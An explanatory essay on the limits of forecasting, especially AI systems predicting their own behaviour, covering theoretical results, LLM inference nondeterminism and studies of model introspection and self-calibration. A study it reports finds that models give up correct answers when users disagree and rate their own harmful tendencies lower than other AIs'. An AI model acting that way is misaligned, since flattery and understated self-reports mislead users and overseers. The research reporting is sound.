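A few outcomes were much more predictable, including household income (0.53) and the teenager's height (0.62). For height, a formula using only the child's sex and height at age nine did as well as the selected model. Measures that combined several survey answers were also somewhat easier to predict than single answers, probably because random variations partly cancel out, as they do in weekly weather averages.

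Cantrell and colleagues used only half of the available families and standard machine-learning methods, so newer AI models might do better. But a better model can't recover facts that nobody recorded. They cite a study in which data from a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than much larger government records did, largely because the survey data included whether people intended to have children.

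Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the original study. They concluded that researchers should expect unpredictability in many tasks of this kind, even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Some prediction error arises because a model learns the relationship between data and outcomes imperfectly, and more examples can reduce it. The rest would remain even if the model learned that relationship perfectly, because families with identical records can have different lives.

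A forecast with a low R² can be useful. Suppose that half of all families have a 10% chance of eviction and the other half have a 30% chance, and that a model estimates every family's risk correctly. Its R² is only about 0.06, because it can't predict which of the high-risk families will be evicted. It could still help a charity decide where to offer support.

### Separating reaction from ignorance

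If a failed forecast would have come true had nobody seen it, then people's reactions to it made it fail. The forecast of a 70% chance of a jam on the bridge would have been right if it had been kept secret, so publishing it made it wrong. Reactions can't explain the poor results on life outcomes, because the families had already given the answers that researchers were predicting. They probably explain little of the error in forecasting contests, since few people change their plans because of a bot's entry.

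Missing facts and chance are much better explanations for those errors. The future may also differ from the training data, as it can in the non-ergodic processes that worry Landgrebe and Smith. Uncomputability doesn't explain the errors, because a program could store the answers to any finite set of questions in a table.

Uncomputability does rule out an AI system that is certain to learn every computable pattern eventually. This matters less in practice than it might seem, because forecasters usually run out of relevant data long before they need such a guarantee. An AI system with more data than people have could still forecast many social events better than people can.

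To account for reactions to its forecasts, the system would also have to predict what would happen after each forecast it might publish. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these conditional forecasts among the abilities that researchers still need to test. If several forecasts would each come true if published, even perfect conditional forecasts wouldn't determine which one to publish. Somebody would have to choose among the outcomes, as in the choice between publishing 50% and 0% for the banks.

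## An AI system predicting itself

Self-prediction, in which an AI system forecasts its own future output or behaviour, is complicated because the system can react to the forecast, as drivers react to a traffic forecast. Philosophers, mathematicians and physicists have given four reasons why self-prediction must sometimes fail. The system might do the opposite of whatever it forecasts. It might have no faster way to find out what it will do than to do it. It might be unable to store a complete description of itself, or to tell how far ahead its forecasts are reliable. These arguments rest on different assumptions, and only the one about speed is very relevant to the language models people use today.

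### Doing the opposite of the forecast

If a program reads a forecast of whether it will print 0 or 1 and then prints the other digit, every forecast it reads will be wrong, as with the person with the two buttons. This contrarian argument assumes only that the program receives the forecast before it acts and always does the opposite.

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even a machine obeying classical physics could not answer every question about its own future. One of his reasons was that giving the machine information about itself changes the state it is predicting.

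Donald MacKay made a similar argument about people in 1960. He imagined a person whose brain works as mechanically as a clock, and an observer who has calculated what that person will choose. If the person believed the forecast, their brain would change, so a forecast that was correct while secret might then be wrong. The observer could sometimes allow for this and find a forecast that would come true if the person believed it. MacKay argued that the person would still be free to reject that forecast, because rejecting it could make it false.

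Neither argument applies to a forecast that the system never receives. Engineers could give the forecast "1" to a copy of the contrarian program, watch it print 0, and write "0" in a sealed envelope. If they then give the same "1" to the original program, it also prints 0, so the sealed forecast is correct even though the one the program received is wrong.

Most systems don't do the opposite of whatever they predict they will do. A model can predict that it will answer in English, read that prediction, and still answer in English. As with the traffic forecasts, there is often a prediction that stays correct after the system reads it.

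### No general shortcut

A secret forecast is useful only if it arrives before the event. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that Turing machines can solve more problems with more time. For example, a machine can solve some problems in about n³ steps that no machine can solve in about n² steps. Unlike most results about hard problems, the theorem doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

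The proof is a diagonal argument with a time limit. Suppose a predictor F can take any program, any input and a number T, and always determine in at most T/2 steps whether the program prints 1 on that input within T steps. We can then build a program D that takes the text of a program P and runs F to determine whether P would print 1 within T steps if given its own text. D prints 0 if F outputs yes and 1 if F outputs no.

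When D receives its own text, F takes at most T/2 steps, and D needs only a few more to reverse the answer. D therefore finishes in time and does the opposite of what F predicted. The same argument applies to any time limit for F that lets D finish within T steps, so a predictor that is always right must sometimes take about T steps.

The argument assumes that T is easy to calculate and large enough to cover D's extra work. Its limit is on steps rather than seconds, so a faster chip can still finish first. It also applies only to methods that work for every program. Many programs, such as the cellular automaton rule 90, have shortcuts, and a model may be able to predict the result of a particular calculation long before completing it.

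Language models face a related limit when they have to predict, without writing out any steps, what they would conclude after a long chain of thought. A transformer that writes polynomially many steps can solve every problem in P, but a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. If a single pass could always predict the final answer, every problem in P would also be in TC⁰, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

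### A program's code and its present state

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 shows that, in any programming language that can express every computable function, we can write a program that obtains its own full text and then does any computation with it. The program does not have to store a complete copy of its own code, which would need to contain another copy, and so on.

The trick is to use the same text once as an instruction and once as data. An English version is:

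Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction again. An AI agent can obtain its own code and parameters more easily by reading them from a disk, if its developers allow it.

A program that has its own code still can't predict its output by running that code from the beginning, because each run starts another and none of them finishes.

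The code is also only part of the program's state, which includes everything in its memory at a given moment. Suppose a computer has 1,000 bits of memory and uses 600 of them to describe its present state. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible descriptions but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so an average of 2⁴⁰⁰ states share each description. Thomas Breuer proved more generally in 1995 that no measuring device can distinguish all the present states of a larger system that contains it, whether the system is classical or quantum.

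Breuer's theorem assumes that the whole system can be in different states while the device's state is the same. The description could be complete if the computer's other 400 bits always repeated the first 400 bits of the description. A separate computer with more memory could also store all 1,000 bits.

David Wolpert proved a different limit in 2008 that applies to devices of any power under any laws of physics. It covers any device that people can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about a world that includes the device. No such device can correctly answer "Will you answer no?", because both answers are wrong. Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot both be able to answer every question about each other correctly if people can set them up independently. For example, we could ask device A whether B will answer yes, and ask B whether A will answer no. A is right only if their answers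 match, and B is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right.

Wolpert's result assumes that a device must answer yes or no and that its answer is part of the world it has to describe. Like the contrarian argument, the result does not rule out an AI system that can answer almost all our questions about its future behaviour.

### Can an agent calculate its own prediction horizon?

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) argues that no AI agent can determine in general how far ahead its forecasts are reliable. The paper assumes that the agent reasons in a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, predicts with finite precision, and faces chaotic environments. To find this limit, the agent would have to decide, for each time t, whether its error stays below some tolerance δ up to t from every starting state. Ganguly argues that the halting problem and Gödel's second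 incompleteness theorem make this impossible in general.

The paper only sketches a proof, and unconvincingly. It assumes that errors grow at least exponentially, so every forecast must fail after a finite time, as in other chaotic systems. An agent that knows the environment's rule and exact starting state could run its usual forecast alongside a calculation with many more digits, and stop when the two differ by δ. The assumed growth guarantees that they eventually will, so the search must end, unlike a program in the halting problem, which may run forever.

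Gödel's second incompleteness theorem doesn't supply the missing step, because a system that cannot prove its own consistency can still prove many statements about every number or every moment, such as that adding 0 to a number never changes it.

It is easy to prove the weaker claim that no program can calculate a forecaster's horizon in every environment. Suppose an environment displays 0 at every step while it runs a program P, and displays 1 if P stops. A forecaster who always predicts 0 will be right forever if and only if P never stops, so a program that could calculate this forecaster's horizon for every P would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This rules out a single method that works in all possible environments, but an agent in a particular environment can still estimate its horizon as weather forecasters do, by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

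### Reflective oracles

One way around the contrarian argument is to predict probabilities instead of definite actions. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a hypothetical oracle that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A program can ask, for example, whether some program prints 1 with probability greater than 50%. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, but may answer at random if it is exactly 50%.

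Suppose a contrarian program queries the oracle with this question about itself, prints 0 if the answer is yes, and prints 1 if the answer is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program prints 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 50%, the program would print 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, which contradicts the assumption. If q were above 50%, the oracle would always have to answer no, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent value is 50%, and at that value the oracle may answer at random.

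The program still does the opposite of every answer it receives. The oracle avoids an error only because neither answer counts as wrong at exactly 50%, so it gives no useful forecast of the program's individual choices.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes reflective oracles that are not computable. A program can approximate them with guesses that eventually settle, but no program can always determine when the guesses have settled. The paper uses the oracles to model players who learn to predict one another, but acknowledges that it is hard to justify assuming that all the players consult the same oracle.

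### Betting on unfinished computations

A forecaster can also assign a sensible probability to the outcome of a computation that hasn't finished. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a computable method based on an imaginary betting market. Each mathematical statement has a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, and the prices change as the method proves more statements. The method sets prices so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

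*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why such prices are reasonable. If the market kept missing a pattern that somebody could find efficiently, a trader could profit from it. For example, suppose a long series of calculations each end in a digit that no fast method can guess, and a tenth of the digits are 7s. The price of "this calculation ends in 7" should approach 0.1, even for calculations that nobody has completed.

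The market can also have prices for statements about itself. For example, a new statement each day could amount to "today's price of this statement is below 0.5". Traders would profit by buying if the prices stayed clearly below 0.5, since the statements would then be true, and by selling if the prices stayed clearly above it. The prices therefore approach 0.5.

These guarantees apply only in the long run, with no general deadline by which the prices become good, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. A logical inductor is still a better model of a real machine than Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor. It shows that a system can reason consistently about its own beliefs without knowing every answer in advance.

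### Running a second copy

The most direct way to predict a language model is to run a second copy with the same input. A model usually chooses each token at random according to the probabilities it calculates. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting number called the seed. If the second copy has the same seed and its arithmetic gives exactly the same results, it will produce the same text.

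Predicting an AI system's output by running a copy on the same input takes as much computation as the original run, so it provides a forecast only if the copy starts earlier or runs on faster hardware. The forecast can also be wrong if engineers add it to the original's prompt, because the two copies then have different inputs and may give different answers.

In practice, identical requests often produce different texts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes giving a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was set to 0, which removes randomness from token selection by making the model always choose the most probable token. The model still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York"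 and eight as "New York City".

The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to such a large number. But 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations to keep the order the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds on a job that normally took 26.

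A tiny rounding difference can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" was slightly more likely than "have" on one setup and slightly less likely on another. Once the outputs differ by one word, each continues from a different text, so the answers can diverge completely.

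Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 setups that differed in processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups, even though it always chose the most probable token. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared on that test and was very small on the others.

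Fixing the seed doesn't solve this problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls only the random choice of tokens, not the arithmetic. When a model chooses tokens at random, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation matters most for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. These engineering problems have known solutions, so developers who need exact reruns can get them at extra expense.

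### Do models predict themselves better than others do?

A model might also predict its own behaviour without a full rerun. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model had to predict the second character of its answer, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

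Untrained models did badly, so the researchers trained each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained other models on the same examples. If the examples were the only source of information, a model should predict itself no better than the other models predict it.

In tests on new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time, even though GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o. More training examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

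Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to behave differently, without giving it any examples of predicting its new behaviour. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would answer, then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, such as predicting the main character's name in a story they would write. A single pass may allow enough computation to work out one word but not a whole story.

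Other experiments have not found this advantage. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models without extra training. They compared each model's answers about which of two sentences was grammatical with the probabilities it gave those sentences, and with the probabilities every other model gave them.

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its answers may match its own probabilities best even if it has no special access to them. Song and colleagues therefore included pairs of models that differed only in their random starting parameters. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. After accounting for similarity, Song and colleagues found no extra advantage when a model predicted itself. The models had not been trained to predict themselves,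 so the result doesn't directly contradict Binder and colleagues, but it shows that a test can easily overstate a model's self-knowledge.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did find an advantage without special training. One task was to predict a particular word among the first ten in an answer, and the best model was right about 60% of the time. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but the comparison didn't adjust for similarity, so it is open to the same objection.

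One of their results suggests a partial shortcut. GPT-5.2 had to predict immediately which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning. These predictions matched its eventual choices more closely than its immediate answers to the dilemma did. The time hierarchy theorem allows this because it rules out only a shortcut that always works.

### Asking a model how it will behave

Developers care more about whether a model will lie or misuse a tool than about the second character of its output. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well nine models could predict such behaviour in themselves, using nine sets of behavioural tests. For example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, and asked it to predict this rate for different academic subjects. They tested three of the models both with and without reasoning.

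The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's forecast about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
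| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The models' predictions seem to capture roughly how AI systems behave, but little of how they differ from one another. On harmful behaviours, the models' estimates for themselves were also about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Larger models were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

Training the model on a record of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions but also changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Its forecasts then partly described the model as it was before training. Popper had a similar worry about giving a machine information about itself, but here the effect comes from the training method, not a logical limit.

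### Detecting a change in the present state

Other experiments test whether models can report what is happening inside them now. The best-known study is *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in 2025. Researchers recorded the internal activity associated with a word such as "dust". In a prompt unrelated to the word, they told a model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. They added the recorded activity to the model's own while it was answering.

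With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't infer the answer from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Injecting the same concepts didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

The result shows that models can sometimes report a change in their internal state, but what they detect is less clear. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models can notice an injection without reliably identifying it, and often guess common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, which suggests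 that they were detecting anything unusual rather than injections specifically. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on Claude Opus 4.1 because outside researchers cannot change its internal activity.

None of these experiments comes close to Breuer's limit. A model that detects one injected concept in five is very far from producing a complete description of its present state, and people who want that description can record the model's activity from outside.

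### Forecasting success at a task

Before starting a long task, an agent ideally knows whether it is likely to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from the ones they couldn't.

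In a second experiment, models were offered nine programming contracts, one at a time, and could accept or decline each. They gained $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that a model could complete half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no profit. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, so the main problem was that those estimates were too high.

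The researchers also asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of longer software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. These tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where some flawed tests rejected correct solutions. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore have been justified, but this doesn't explain the results on the other tasks.

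All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may estimate their chances better. *Blind Spots* (2026) asks models to estimate their chance of success five times before each command-line task, then compares the average estimate with the model's success rate over repeated attempts. If a model estimates a 90% chance and succeeds 60% of the time, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

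### An agent with a day's work ahead

Suppose an AI agent has to say in the morning whether it will finish a software project by the evening. It will read its own forecast, but it has no reason to prove the forecast wrong, so the contrarian argument is unlikely to matter. It also doesn't need a complete description of its present state to make the forecast. Its developers can measure how reliable its forecasts are by comparing past ones with what happened.

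The speed limit matters because the agent has only a few seconds to summarise a day's computation, and no method can do this for every possible task. But programming projects are not designed to make the agent's predictions fail, so it can often base them on similar past projects. If it completed 70 of the last 100 similar projects, 70% is a sensible starting estimate of its chance of success, and is probably more accurate than its own impression of its abilities.

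Even a perfectly reproducible second copy of the agent could not make the forecast certain. During the day, the agent will read new messages from colleagues and new results from outside systems. These don't exist yet in the morning, so a copy that runs ahead has to guess what they will contain.
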